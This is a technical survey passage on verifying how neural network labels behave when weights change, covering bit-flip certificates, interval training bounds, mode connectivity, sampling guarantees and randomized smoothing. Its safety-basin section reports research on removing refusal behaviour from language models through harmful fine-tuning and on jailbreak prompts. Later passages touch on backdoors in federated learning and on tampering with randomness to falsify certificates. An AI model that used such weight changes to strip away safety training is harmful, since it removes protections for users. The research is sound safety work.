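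With 4-bit storage, for example, the number −1 is 1111. Flipping one bit can turn it into −2, −3, −5 or 7. Flipping the leading bit, which determines the sign, causes the largest change.

Checking each possible change separately takes too long for all but small networks. A network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons has 129,900 parameters. With 8-bit storage, there are 162 ways to flip one to four bits of a parameter, so even changing one parameter at a time gives about 21 million altered networks to verify.

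BFAVerifier instead represents a parameter as a symbol whose value lies in an interval, so it can check many changes at once. It uses separate intervals for negative and positive values because the bounds are tighter when the sign is known. The 4-bit weight above gets an interval from −5 to −1 and a separate value of 7. The tool then bounds the logits with linear functions, as Weng and colleagues do, but it bounds the product of the unknown weight and the ReLU in a single step, which loses less precision than bounding the ReLU first. If the bounds don't prove the claim, the tool halves the interval and checks each half, continuing down to single values if necessary.

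BFAVerifier passes the parameters that remain unproved to an exact solver. It writes the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. Some of these variables choose the parameter and its new value, and others record whether each ReLU is on or off. The solver searches for an input and a parameter change that together give a different label. Like branch-and-bound, this method is complete for ReLU networks.

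In a test on up to 100 weights and 100 biases from each layer of 8-bit networks, the interval method took about 15 GPU hours, compared with 488 for checking every change separately. It also proved slightly more parameters safe.

Zhang and colleagues then let any parameter in the network change. Some networks classified MNIST digits, and the others were for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each task had a one-hour limit.

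| Network | Tasks | Proved | Counterexample found | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, six small 8-bit networks, single images, one flipped bit | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
| MNIST, three hidden layers of 100 | 360 | 316 | 10 | 34 |
| MNIST, five hidden layers of 100 | 360 | 296 | 10 | 54 |
| ACAS Xu, six hidden layers of 50 | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |

The six small networks have between about 8,000 and 52,000 parameters. Zhang and colleagues report that the tool solved every task on their small MNIST networks, but they also count a task as solved when the tool finds a counterexample. In the setting shown in the first row, flipping one bit could change the label in more than half of the tasks.

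The two larger MNIST networks were much more robust. When the input region contained only the image itself, the tool proved 239 of 240 tasks and found a counterexample for the other. All 88 tasks that timed out involved the largest input region. Zhang and colleagues also tested networks with up to six million parameters, but let only a sample of the parameters change.

These certificates allow only one parameter to change at a time. Allowing two to change together would mean covering about 8.4 billion pairs in the largest network in the table, and Zhang and colleagues leave how to group them efficiently to future work. They also leave out ordinary floating-point weights, for which a flipped bit in the exponent can turn 0.078125 into about 2.7 × 10³⁷. An interval containing both values would rarely lead to a proof.

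A successful result also does not always cover the values between the old weight and the new one. For the 4-bit weight, the tool checks −1 and 7 but doesn't need to check values between them, such as 3. A memory fault makes the weight jump directly from one value to the other, so checking those two is enough to show that the label stays the same after the fault. Someone interpolating between the two networks would need a certificate that covers the whole interval from −1 to 7.

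### Boxes that enclose whole training runs

The boxes so far had limits chosen in advance. With retraining, the limits are unknown. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) computes a box that is guaranteed to contain all the weights that training could have produced if some of the examples had been different. The user specifies how the data may differ, for example that up to n examples may be removed, replaced or mislabeled. The starting weights, the order of the examples and settings such as the learning rate must stay the same.

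An ordinary training step computes the average gradient g over a batch of examples and changes the weights from θ to θ − αg, where α is the learning rate. Abstract Gradient Training keeps a lower limit θ_L and an upper limit θ_U for every weight. At each step it finds limits g_L and g_U on the average gradient, valid for every weight setting in the current box and every allowed change to the batch. The new box is

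θ_L ← θ_L − α·g_U

θ_U ← θ_U − α·g_L

The limits are crossed because a larger gradient lowers the weight further.

The method finds the gradient limits by passing intervals forward through the network, through the derivative of the loss, and backward through the layers as in ordinary training. This gives an interval for each example's gradient. How the method combines these intervals depends on the allowed change. If up to n examples in a batch of b may be missing, the upper limit on a weight's gradient is the average of the b − n largest upper limits from individual examples.

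A new example could have an arbitrarily large gradient, so replacement requires training to clip every coordinate of each example's gradient to between −κ and κ. The n new examples can then add at most nκ to each coordinate of the sum. The certificate applies only to training with this clipping. With intervals, the procedure typically increases the running time of ordinary training by less than a factor of two.

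To check the label of a test input, Sosnin and colleagues pass it through the network using the final box of weights instead of exact values. If the lower limit of the predicted class's logit is above the upper limit of every other logit, every allowed dataset leads to the same label. They call such a prediction certified stable, and certified correct if the label is also true. If the certificate covers the removal of up to n examples, retraining without those examples would give the same label.

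The final box contains the straight line between the weights of any two networks that the allowed datasets could produce, so averaging their weights can't change a certified label. But the box may not contain the starting weights, and a certificate for it doesn't show that the label stayed fixed during training. Showing that would require a certified box for every training step, large enough to contain the weights both before and after the step.

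Fine-tuning gives some of the best results, because fewer weights can change. Sosnin and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to tell normal retinal scans from abnormal ones, then fine-tuned only its last layer to recognize another kind of abnormality. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of them of the new kind. The certified accuracy stayed above the network's accuracy before fine-tuning as long as fewer than 600 of the new scans in each batch could be mislabeled.

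They also compared certificates against wrong labels on MNIST, after reducing each image to 32 features. An older method, deep partition aggregation, gave stronger guarantees at every number of wrong labels tested. That method trains many models on separate parts of the data and lets them vote, so a wrong label can affect only one model. Its published results used 3,000 models and took about 20 hours, while Abstract Gradient Training computed its bounds in a few seconds. Deep partition aggregation also certifies only the ensemble's vote, so it can't certify a single network.

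### Why the boxes grow

Subtracting one update rule from the other shows how the width of the box changes:

new width = old width + α·(g_U − g_L)

Since g_U is never below g_L, the box never shrinks. In real training, by contrast, runs that start apart often come together.

A single weight θ with loss θ²/2 has gradient θ. If θ starts between −1 and 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, a gradient descent step multiplies it by 0.9, so it ends up between −0.9 and 0.9. The interval rule gives −1.1 to 1.1 because it treats the weight and its gradient as independent, allowing a weight of 1 with a gradient of −1, although the two are always equal here. After 100 steps, the true range has shrunk by a factor of about 38,000, while the box has grown by a factor of about 14,000.

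In a neural network, wider limits on the weights give wider limits on the activations and gradients, which then widen the limits on the weights further. The method also chooses the worst n examples separately for each weight, although a real dataset can only change in one way at a time. With more than two classes, the usual training loss makes the limits looser still. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often required large batches or few passes through the data, and that wider or deeper networks generally had weaker guarantees.

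Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz developed two related methods in 2024, which Sosnin and colleagues describe as narrower in scope than their own. FullCert passes intervals through training in a similar way. MIBP-Cert, originally called BiCert, addresses the loss of precision by writing a whole training step as one exact optimization problem. The problem includes products of unknown weights and unknown activations, and variables that indicate which ReLUs are on. A solver then finds the smallest and largest possible values of each parameter after the step. In the one-weight example, it would use the fact that the weight and its gradient are equal, and the interval would shrink to the correct range, −0.9 to 0.9.

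Such problems are NP-hard in general, and each parameter needs two of them at every step. MIBP-Cert also handles one training step at a time, so it loses the relations between parameters when the next step starts from a new box. Sosnin and colleagues extended the exact formulation to cover many steps at once. They tested it by training a ten-parameter classifier for 14 steps on 128 points, one of which might have the wrong label. The table gives the total width of the ten final intervals.

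| Method | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Exact, one step at a time | 198.5 | 290 seconds |
| Linear approximation, all steps together | 207.7 | 157 seconds |
| Exact, all steps together | 15.3 | 3,240 seconds |

The second row is the closest to MIBP-Cert, although Sosnin and colleagues used their own formulation and didn't run the original tool. Solving one step exactly removes less than half of the width. Solving all 14 steps together removes about 95%, but it takes 54 minutes for ten parameters. Solving the steps together requires a separate copy of every parameter for every training step, so it is far from practical for an ordinary neural network.

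The exact result gives the tightest possible box, because for each limit some wrong label produces a classifier that reaches it. A few inputs near the decision boundary remain uncertified even though no wrong label changes their class. This happens because the box includes weight combinations that no single training run produces, in which one parameter takes its value from one wrong label and another parameter from a different one.

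### Bounds on test performance from the same boxes

*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, October 2026) uses these boxes to prove generalization bounds, which limit the gap between a network's average loss on new data and on its training data. A standard argument links this gap to the effect of replacing one training example. If replacing any one example would barely change the loss on new data, the network can't have relied heavily on memorizing particular examples.

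The difficulty is that a certificate applies to one training set, while the standard argument averages over all the training sets that might have been drawn. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker bridge the two by also considering training sets further away. Let U_k be a limit on the effect of replacing one example, valid for every training set that differs from the observed one in up to k of its n examples. To find it, they compute a box for k + 1 replacements and bound how much the loss on new data can vary within that box. They then take the largest value of U_k·e^(−βk) over all k, where β is a positive number fixed in advance, and call it B. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected gap is at most

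B · exp(β·√((n/2)·ln(1/δ)) + nβ²/8)

With β = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, the exponential factor is about 3.9 for a training set of any size. Computing n separate boxes is unnecessary because a box that covers many replacements also covers fewer. A few training runs are enough, though more runs give a tighter bound.

The argument works only if the box is finite, even when every training example may change. Clipping keeps it finite. In one experiment, a small network trained for 200 steps with a learning rate of 0.05 and a clipping limit of 0.1. If the clipping applies to each coordinate, as in Abstract Gradient Training, no weight can end up more than 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1 away from its starting value, whatever the data.

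The resulting bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than earlier guaranteed bounds, but they became looser as networks got deeper. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker applied them to classifiers that detect hate speech from the internal activations of language models, including Gemma-4-E2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In these experiments the boxes covered only the small classifier on top, and the language model's weights stayed fixed. The bound is also on average loss over possible training sets, and this average can stay low while the labels of individual inputs change. Certifying an individual label still requires passing its input through the box and comparing the logits.

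## Experiments that test a path at sampled points

Certificates for whole boxes of weights work best on small networks or small weight changes. Most of what researchers know about paths between large trained networks comes from evaluating the network at a few points on the path and plotting the results. This takes less computation and works even for networks with billions of weights, but it leaves the stretches between the points unchecked.

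### Mode connectivity

Two trained networks are mode connected if a continuous path of low loss joins them. They are linearly mode connected if the straight line between them is such a path. For a straight line, the usual measure is the loss barrier:

max over t of loss(θ(t)) − ½·[loss(θ_A) + loss(θ_B)]

A barrier near zero means that no network on the line does noticeably worse than the two endpoints do on average.

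Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, review the research on low-loss paths between trained networks. In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and, separately, Draxler and colleagues connected independently trained image classifiers by bent or curved paths of low loss. Frankle and colleagues showed in 2020 that a straight line can be enough when two networks share the early part of their training. Entezari and colleagues and Ainsworth and colleagues then found straight lines with almost no rise in loss between independently trained networks, after reordering the neurons of one to match the other.

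Some networks don't need this reordering of neurons, because separate training runs tend to give the same neuron the same role. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, trace this to fixed parts of the architecture, such as a set of untrained weights, that make a feature easier for one neuron to compute than for another.

Small details of training can determine whether a barrier appears. Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of small networks from the same starting weights but with the data in a different order, in *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*. They measured the barrier in error rate instead of loss. For networks with one hidden layer on MNIST digits, stochastic gradient descent gave a test barrier of 0.05 percentage points. Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, gave 2.86 points at a high learning rate, and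 raising the rate gradually at the start of training cut this to 0.23.

The difference was far larger in eight-layer networks with no activation functions, which can compute only linear functions. Their barrier was 0.06 points with stochastic gradient descent and about 74 points with Adam, although every endpoint classified more than 90% of test images correctly.

Altıntaş and colleagues call networks connected if the barrier is low, for example below 0.02. On MNIST's 10,000 test images, that threshold allows up to 200 more errors at the worst point on the path than the endpoints make on average. So even with a perfectly measured barrier, we would know little about the label of any one image.

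### A maximum over a grid

The definition takes the maximum over every t from 0 to 1, but an experiment can test only a finite grid of values. Altıntaş and colleagues used 11 equally spaced points, which they describe as the convention in the literature, and Kiss and colleagues used 25. The largest value on a grid can't exceed the true maximum, so a measured barrier is a lower bound on the real one. The barrier measured at 74 points is therefore at least that large, but the one measured at 0.05 points could in principle be larger if the maximum falls between sampled values of t.

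Sampling a path more finely makes it less plausible that the loss rises unseen between the sampled points. Yao and colleagues extended mode connectivity to two kinds of model that aren't classifiers, one that generates pictures of flowers and one that matches photographs with captions. Each path consists of thousands of short straight segments. At every step, they moved some layers slightly toward the second network, then trained until the loss was low again. For the caption-matching model, they also evaluated 20 points between each pair of consecutive steps, or about 172,000 points over the 8,600 steps. The highest training loss rose by less than 5.3%.

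This is strong evidence that the loss has no wide peaks along the path, but the closeness of two points alone doesn't reliably show that the loss stays low between them. Near the end of the flower model's path, the weights in each layer pointed in almost the same direction as those of the target network. The loss still reached 0.038 on the straight line across the short remaining gap, higher than the maximum of 0.034 on the path up to that point.

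In the two-neuron network, sampling ten points missed a label flip when b was 2.01, and finer grids can miss flips too. At x = 1 with b = 2.001, the score on the straight path from A to B is negative only for t between about 0.489 and 0.511. A grid of 20 equally spaced points, including both ends, has its two middle points at about 0.474 and 0.526, so every sampled label is positive.

Grids of 11 and 25 points catch this flip only because they happen to include the midpoint. If the path stops 90% of the way from A to B, the flip is no longer at the path's midpoint, and all three grids miss it.

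| Points on the grid | Lowest sampled score, A to B | Lowest sampled score, path stopped at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | −0.001 | +0.012 |
| 20 | +0.0045 | +0.0025 |
| 25 | −0.001 | +0.00025 |

A grid that includes both ends of the path can miss only temporary changes, since a label that changes permanently is still different at the end. But a temporary change can last for almost the whole gap between neighboring points, which is a tenth of the path with 11 points and about 4% with 25. The small positive scores in the table suggest that a label might flip, but by themselves they can't show whether it does.

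Sampling is much better at estimating how many labels change than at checking whether a particular label does. With b = 3, every input between 0.75 and 1.5 changes label somewhere on the path from A to B. The 20-point grid misses only those above about 1.496, or roughly one in 180 if the inputs are spread evenly. Its estimate of the share of inputs that flip is therefore nearly right, even though it misses the change at x = 1.498.

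### Steady loss, steady accuracy and changing labels

Most of these experiments record loss or accuracy rather than the label of each input. Loss can improve while accuracy falls, because the usual training loss depends on the probability the network gives the true class. Suppose one network is right on six of ten images, giving the true class a probability of 0.99 on each, and wrong on the other four, giving it only 0.001. Its average loss is 2.77. A second network is right on only five, giving the true class 0.6 on those and 0.3 on the rest. Its average loss is lower, at 0.86, because its mistakes are less confident.

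In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) trained pairs of classifiers with three hidden layers on separate halves of CIFAR-10. The line between the two networks had no barrier in test loss, yet accuracy along it fell by about 16 percentage points on average. In their explanation, the endpoints had a high test loss because of overfitting, and mixing their weights lowered that loss without making more predictions correct.

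They also compared the mistakes of networks sampled from lines with low barriers. Two such ResNets gave the same wrong label to 19.7% of test images on average, compared with 10.5% for ResNets trained from different starting weights. Networks on one line therefore resemble each other, but the two ResNets also gave different wrong labels to another 4.5% of images. At least 4.5% of labels therefore differed between networks that count as linearly connected. For networks with one hidden layer, the share of images given different wrong labels was 16.5%.

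Kiss and colleagues counted correct labels gained and lost separately, since the two cancel out in an accuracy figure. They reordered the neurons of one wide image classifier to match another's, then moved its weights a tenth of the way toward the other's. The label changes on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, averaged over 50 pairs of classifiers, were as follows.

| Change | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 60 |
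| Right to wrong | 40 |
| One wrong label to another | 19 |
| Total | 120 |

The rows don't quite add up because of rounding. The net gain is about 20 images, or 0.2 percentage points, but six times as many labels changed. In networks a quarter as wide, about 90 labels changed while accuracy rose by 0.05 points, equivalent to five images. Both counts compare the starting network with a single other point on the path, so they leave out labels that changed and changed back before that point and any changes after it.

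About 111 of the 120 changed labels went to the class that the original network had ranked second. We would expect this from margins, since labels are most likely to change where two classes were nearly tied. The logits after the move were almost proportional to those before it. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number changes no labels, so the label changes came from small departures from proportionality.

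The rise in accuracy near the ends of the path, which Kiss and colleagues call BUMP, also shows that researchers can plot an effect without discussing it. Kiss and colleagues found similar rises in earlier figures by McMahan and colleagues (2017), Ainsworth and colleagues (2023) and Theus and colleagues (2025), none of whom analyzed them. Researchers looking for barriers concentrate on the worst point, which is usually near the middle, and a rise of 0.2 points is easy to overlook on a plot that also shows a deep drop.

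To test whether disturbing the weights alone could explain the rise, Kiss and colleagues moved the same tenth of the way toward random points as far away as the second network. Accuracy changed by −0.002 points on average, and it varied little even over the whole distance. When they went five times as far, it stayed nearly constant for a while and then fell sharply.

A generative model's output can change even when its loss stays steady. Yao and colleagues generated 1,000 images at each of 41 points along the flower model's path. The training loss hardly differed from its values at the endpoints, but a standard measure of image quality was generally worse between them.

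### Safety basins in language models

Language models also show a flat region followed by a sharp drop along random directions. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied four open models trained to refuse harmful requests. They chose a random direction in weight space, scaled it layer by layer to match the size of the model's weights, and moved the model along it in 20 steps. At each step they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted the answers that contained no refusal phrase.

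In all four models, the refusal rate stayed almost unchanged within some distance of the original weights and then collapsed abruptly, like a step function. Peng and colleagues call the flat region a safety basin. Results from three random directions were close to the average over eight, so the basin didn't depend much on the choice of directions.

By contrast, fine-tuning LLaMA2-7B-chat for five passes over ten harmful examples raised its compliance with 520 harmful requests from 0.2% to 85.2%. Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 100 harmful examples and tracked it after each pass. It moved steadily away from its starting point and out of the basin. When they added 100 safe examples to the training data, the model stayed in the basin and still refused nearly all harmful requests.

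Both results can hold because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular. In n dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them has an average size of about √(2/(πn)), or about 0.00001 for seven billion weights. A random step therefore moves the model in any particular direction, such as the one harmful fine-tuning takes, by only about a hundred-thousandth of the step's length. If the tendency to refuse falls steeply in that one direction and is flat in the others, a random step would have to be about 100,000 times as long as a step in that direction to do the same damage, and testing three thousand random directions instead of three would make little difference.

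When Peng and colleagues plotted the course of fine-tuning, they used the line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones, because earlier work had shown that random directions capture almost none of the movement. Sampling that line is the right experiment once both endpoints exist. Before the change is made, random directions can substitute for the line, but they do so poorly if the change has a purpose.

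Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared random directions with the most damaging direction they could find using gradient steps, keeping the length of the weight change the same. Along the most damaging direction, the models lost all the measured abilities at the smallest distance tested. For one model, they concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the safety score unchanged at a given noise level. But training doesn't choose its direction at random, so it may follow one of the remaining directions.

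Ordinary fine-tuning lies between these extremes. Chen and colleagues compared three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters:

- Along the direction to its developers' own long-context version, safety held about as well as in random directions.
- Along the direction produced by fine-tuning on a general set of instructions, the basin was narrower.
- Along the direction produced by ten steps of training on harmful examples, safety collapsed quickly while scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up.

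They describe the last direction as nearly the worst possible. That fits safety, but the true worst-case direction also destroyed the other abilities.

A basin is defined by averages, so individual answers can change inside it. Chen and colleagues found that the wording of the models' answers often changed within the basin while the final answer stayed correct, even when the models always chose the most likely next token. Each change in wording starts with a different token, which strictly counts as a changed label.

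Peng and colleagues also tested jailbreak prompts, which are texts designed to make a model comply with a harmful request. Four of six worked on the original LLaMA2 model, but small random changes to the weights made some copies much more resistant. Attackers often tune these prompts against one exact set of weights, which probably leaves the prompts close to the boundary between refusing and complying.

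The shape of the basin also depends on what researchers measure. Peng and colleagues saw a flat region only for safety, while performance on knowledge questions declined gradually from the center. Chen and colleagues found flat regions for mathematics, coding and general knowledge as well when they scored generated answers as right or wrong, but the curves became smooth when they used the probabilities of answers instead. A right-or-wrong score stays the same while a margin shrinks toward zero, so researchers can't tell from a flat region how near its edge is.

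If safety depended on a few known directions, experimenters could concentrate their samples there. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proposed an alignment direction, defined as the difference between the weights of a safety-trained model and those of its counterpart without safety training. The model stayed safe when its weights moved a long way in this direction, but quickly became unsafe when they moved in the direction of harmful fine-tuning. The two directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.0006, and Yang and colleagues conclude that updates perpendicular to the alignment direction are the dangerous ones.

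This doesn't follow, because their random directions were also nearly perpendicular to it, with a cosine of about 0.008, and Peng and colleagues found safety to be robust in random directions. Penalizing perpendicular updates still worked well. When a tenth of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, the penalty cut the share of unsafe answers from 17.6% to 4.0% without lowering accuracy on the intended task. The penalty may work partly by restraining almost the entire update.

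In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such special directions in five models and found none specific to safety. They took the leading directions of the weight change made by safety training, then kept only the part of a later update that lay in those directions. This preserved more of the update's effect than keeping the same number of random directions, whether the update came from useful or harmful training. Removing that part reduced harmful behavior and mathematical ability together. Researchers have not yet found a small set of directions that could be sampled in place of all the others.

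### Slopes estimated from samples

A bound on the slope would limit what can happen between sampled points. The best-known attempt to estimate such a bound from samples is CLEVER, a robustness score that Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced for changes to the input in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. CLEVER starts from the sound pairwise certificate described earlier. For each class j other than the predicted class, let L_j be the steepest slope of the gap between the two classes' logits anywhere within distance R of the input x. The certified radius is the smallest value, over all j, of the gap at x divided by L_j, or R if R is smaller.

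L_j is usually impossible to compute exactly for a large network, so CLEVER estimates it. The method draws many batches of random points within distance R of x and records the steepest slope in each batch. It then fits a distribution to these slopes using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in samples. The upper limit of this distribution is the estimate of L_j. The calculation is fast enough for large ImageNet classifiers, and Weng and colleagues found that the scores agreed well with the sizes of the input changes that strong attacks needed.

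The theorem is sound, but using an estimate of L_j makes the test unsound. A certificate needs an upper bound on L_j, and the steepest slope in a sample is a lower bound because it can't exceed the true L_j. Fitting a distribution pushes the estimate above the sampled maximum, but not necessarily as far as L_j. If the estimate is still too small, dividing the margin by it gives too large a radius. Goodfellow (2018) makes this objection in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*.

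Goodfellow's counterexample relies on gradient masking, in which a network's slopes give little sign of how its output changes over a larger distance. Attacks that follow the slope then fail to find changes that do exist, and CLEVER fails in the same way. A score built from two ReLUs is enough to show the problem:

score = 1 − 2,000,000·[ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.500001)]

The score is 1 up to x = 0.5, falls to −1 over the next millionth, and stays there. If CLEVER samples 10,000 random points within 0.5 of the input x = 0.4, there is about a 99% chance that none of them lands on the steep stretch. Every sampled slope is then zero, so the estimated L is zero and CLEVER reports the largest radius it can, 0.5, even though the label changes at a distance of 0.1. The true Lipschitz constant on this range is 2,000,000, so a sound certificate would guarantee the label only up to a distance of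 0.0000005, which is correct but very conservative.

Later in 2018, Weng, Zhang and colleagues responded to the problem of gradient masking with *On Extensions of CLEVER*. CLEVER already samples many points around the input and uses logits, whose slopes don't vanish the way those of near-certain probabilities do. For networks that first pass the input through a step with no useful slope, such as rounding, they added backward pass differentiable approximation, which runs the real step when computing the output but uses a smooth approximation when computing slopes. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier. They also proved a second guarantee for classifiers smooth enough to have a well-defined curvature, and estimated its constants from samples in the same way.

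These changes deal with common forms of masking, but they don't turn the estimate into a bound. The score above contains only ordinary ReLUs, so it has no rounding step to replace. Smoothing its two corners would give it a well-defined curvature, but that curvature would be zero except around the same millionth of the range, which random points would miss again.

The same problem arises for changes in the weights. Evans and Tanner measured the slope at only one weight setting. Measuring it at more settings along the path would raise their estimate of L but would not prove that the estimate was high enough. Sampled slopes are still useful for judging how loose a computed bound could be, as with the globally robust networks.

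## Statistical guarantees from random samples

A grid of sampled points can miss a label change, and it doesn't limit how much of the path the change covers. Points drawn at random do give such a limit, with a known chance of error. Suppose that an input's label differs from its starting label on a share q of the path, and we draw n values of t independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The chance that every one of them misses the changed part is

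(1 − q)ⁿ ≤ e^(−qn)

If q is larger than ln(1/α)/n, this chance is below α. So if every sampled label matches the starting label, we can conclude with confidence 1 − α that the changed share is at most ln(1/α)/n. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.01, the limit is 4.605/1,000, or about 0.46% of the path.

The argument assumes nothing about the network, so it works as well for seven billion weights as for four. It also extends to a whole test set without extra samples, if a point counts as changed when any test label differs there. If some sampled points have changed, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities, gives the limit. For example, three changed points out of 1,000 give a limit of about 1.0% at the same confidence. Chen and colleagues used this interval with 100,000 samples to support their claim that more than 90% of random directions leave a model's safety score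 unchanged. At twice the noise level, the figure fell to 65%.

Random sampling can bound the fraction of the path on which the label flips, but no number of samples n can show that it never flips. Take the two-neuron network with b = 2.000001 and x = 1. On the straight path from A to B, the label flips in a band around the midpoint that covers 0.07% of the path, and 1,000 random points all miss this band about half the time. When they do, the claim that the label flips on at most 0.46% of the path is still true. More points would lower this limit, but moving b closer to 2 makes the band as narrow as we like. The band hardly matters to someone who will stop at a random t, but averaging A and B equally gives a network in the middle of it.

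### A majority vote under noise

Random samples can also support a claim about every change up to a certain size, but only for a different classifier. Randomized smoothing replaces a network with a majority vote. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input, many times over, and returns the label that the network gives most often. Let p be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the label c. If p is above ½, the vote returns c for every input within a Euclidean distance of

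σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The radius is 1.28σ for p = 0.9 and 3.09σ for p = 0.999. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) credits the result to Cohen and colleagues (2019), and proves that σ may differ between inputs as long as it is constant within each certified region.

The formula comes from a worst case. Moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Given only p, the probability of label c can fall most when a flat boundary perpendicular to δ separates c from the other labels and the cloud moves straight toward it. The probability then depends only on the distance from the cloud's center to the boundary, so it falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which reaches ½ when ‖δ‖ equals the certified radius.

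*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that, for any classifier, the bound depends only on p and the noise. Smoothing therefore provides the Lipschitz bound that deep networks lack. No matter how steep the network is, σ·Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most the distance the input moves, so it acts as a margin with L = 1.

A second version of the formula also uses the runner-up's probability p_B, giving a radius of (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). If the top class has probability 0.4 and the runner-up 0.1, the first formula certifies nothing and the second gives 0.51σ. But the second formula requires bounds on several probabilities at once, and Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that some earlier work divided the permitted error α incorrectly among them. Giving each of the C classes α/C is safe, but Delattre and colleagues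 get tighter bounds by grouping the unlikely classes together.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the procedure estimates it. It uses a small sample to choose the class c, then a larger, fresh sample to compute a lower confidence limit on p, which replaces p in the formula. If all 100,000 noisy copies give label c, then p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 3.8σ. A radius of 5σ at the same confidence would require about 24 million copies, all giving label c.

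These figures assume sound random numbers. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) showed in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* that someone who tampers with the random number generator can make the certified robustness wrong by a factor of up to 81, while the generator still passes standard tests. Rounding errors can also invalidate the guarantee.

### Adding the noise to the weights

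The theorem is about Gaussian noise and a yes-or-no outcome, so it also holds if we fix the input and add the noise to the weights. The vote is then over many noisy copies of the network. The certificate for this vote covers every weight change up to the radius, including every path that stays within that distance of the starting weights.

In network A with b = 3 and x = 1, adding noise with σ = 0.1 to the four weights leaves the label positive in about 99.992% of noisy copies. This gives a certified radius of about 0.38. The straight path to B moves at speed 4, so the certificate holds for t up to about 0.094, roughly the same range as the integrated local constant gave. The nearest weights that flip the original network's label are 0.379 away, so smoothing reduces the radius very little here.

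But the guarantee covers the vote, and the original network can behave differently. Suppose a network's label is positive except when one weight lies between 1 and 1.001. With σ = 0.1, at most 0.4% of noisy copies fall in that band, so the vote is positive for every value of the weight. Yet the original network's label flips twice as the weight moves from 0 to 2. *Position* (2025) describes the same distinction for input noise, where the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier. Benefiting from the guarantee requires deploying the vote, which means running many copies of the network for each prediction.

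### Watermarks that survive weight changes

*Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) applies randomized smoothing to a network's weights to help owners recognize stolen networks. The owner trains the network to give preset, usually wrong, labels to a secret "trigger set" of images. An independently trained network is unlikely to give those labels, so high accuracy on the trigger set suggests theft. A thief may try to erase this watermark by training the network further.

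To check for the watermark, the owner makes many copies of the network with noise added to the weights, measures each copy's accuracy on the trigger set, and takes the median. A copy passes if its accuracy is at least a. By the smoothing theorem, if a share Φ(ε/σ) of the copies pass, then at least half still pass after any weight change of size below ε, so the median stays at or above a. With σ = 1 and ε = 1, the required share is 84%. Bansal and colleagues estimated the share that passed from 10,000 copies, and they also trained on the trigger set with noisy weights so that most copies would pass.

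The table gives the certified trigger-set accuracy for ResNet-18 networks, with text stamped on the trigger images.

| Largest weight change (Euclidean) | MNIST, σ = 1 | CIFAR-10, σ = 1 | CIFAR-10, σ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 51% | 98% |
| 1.2 | 0% | 5% | 74% |

The noisy training lowered ordinary CIFAR-10 accuracy from 89.3% to 86.0% at σ = 1 and 84.2% at σ = 1.2. The certified radii are respectable compared with the damage a weight change can do. An attack on the weights cut a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 67% at distance 1 and to 8%, no better than guessing, at 1.8, where the network would be useless to a thief. But ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights much further without ruining the network. At a low learning rate, it moved the CIFAR-10 weights by 2.85 in the first pass through the data, so they left the certified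 region about a third of the way through that pass.

A certified accuracy of 51% doesn't guarantee that any particular trigger image keeps its label, since a different 51% of the images could be right after the change. If the certified accuracy is 100%, at least half of the noisy copies of the network label every image correctly, so all the labels stay fixed, apart from exact ties.

The experiments also show how much the vote and the network can differ. After 50 passes of fine-tuning at the low learning rate, the median accuracy of the noisy CIFAR-10 copies on the trigger set was still 100%. Without noise, the thief's fine-tuned network was right on only 9.4% of the trigger images, so most of its trigger labels had changed. The figure for a watermark made without noisy training was higher, at 17.2%.

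### Backdoors in federated learning

In federated learning, many clients train copies of a model on their own data, and a server averages the results. A malicious client can plant a backdoor by adding a pattern to its training examples so that the shared model mislabels any input with that pattern. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021) designed *CRFL* to certify that a backdoor attempt of limited size hasn't changed a prediction.

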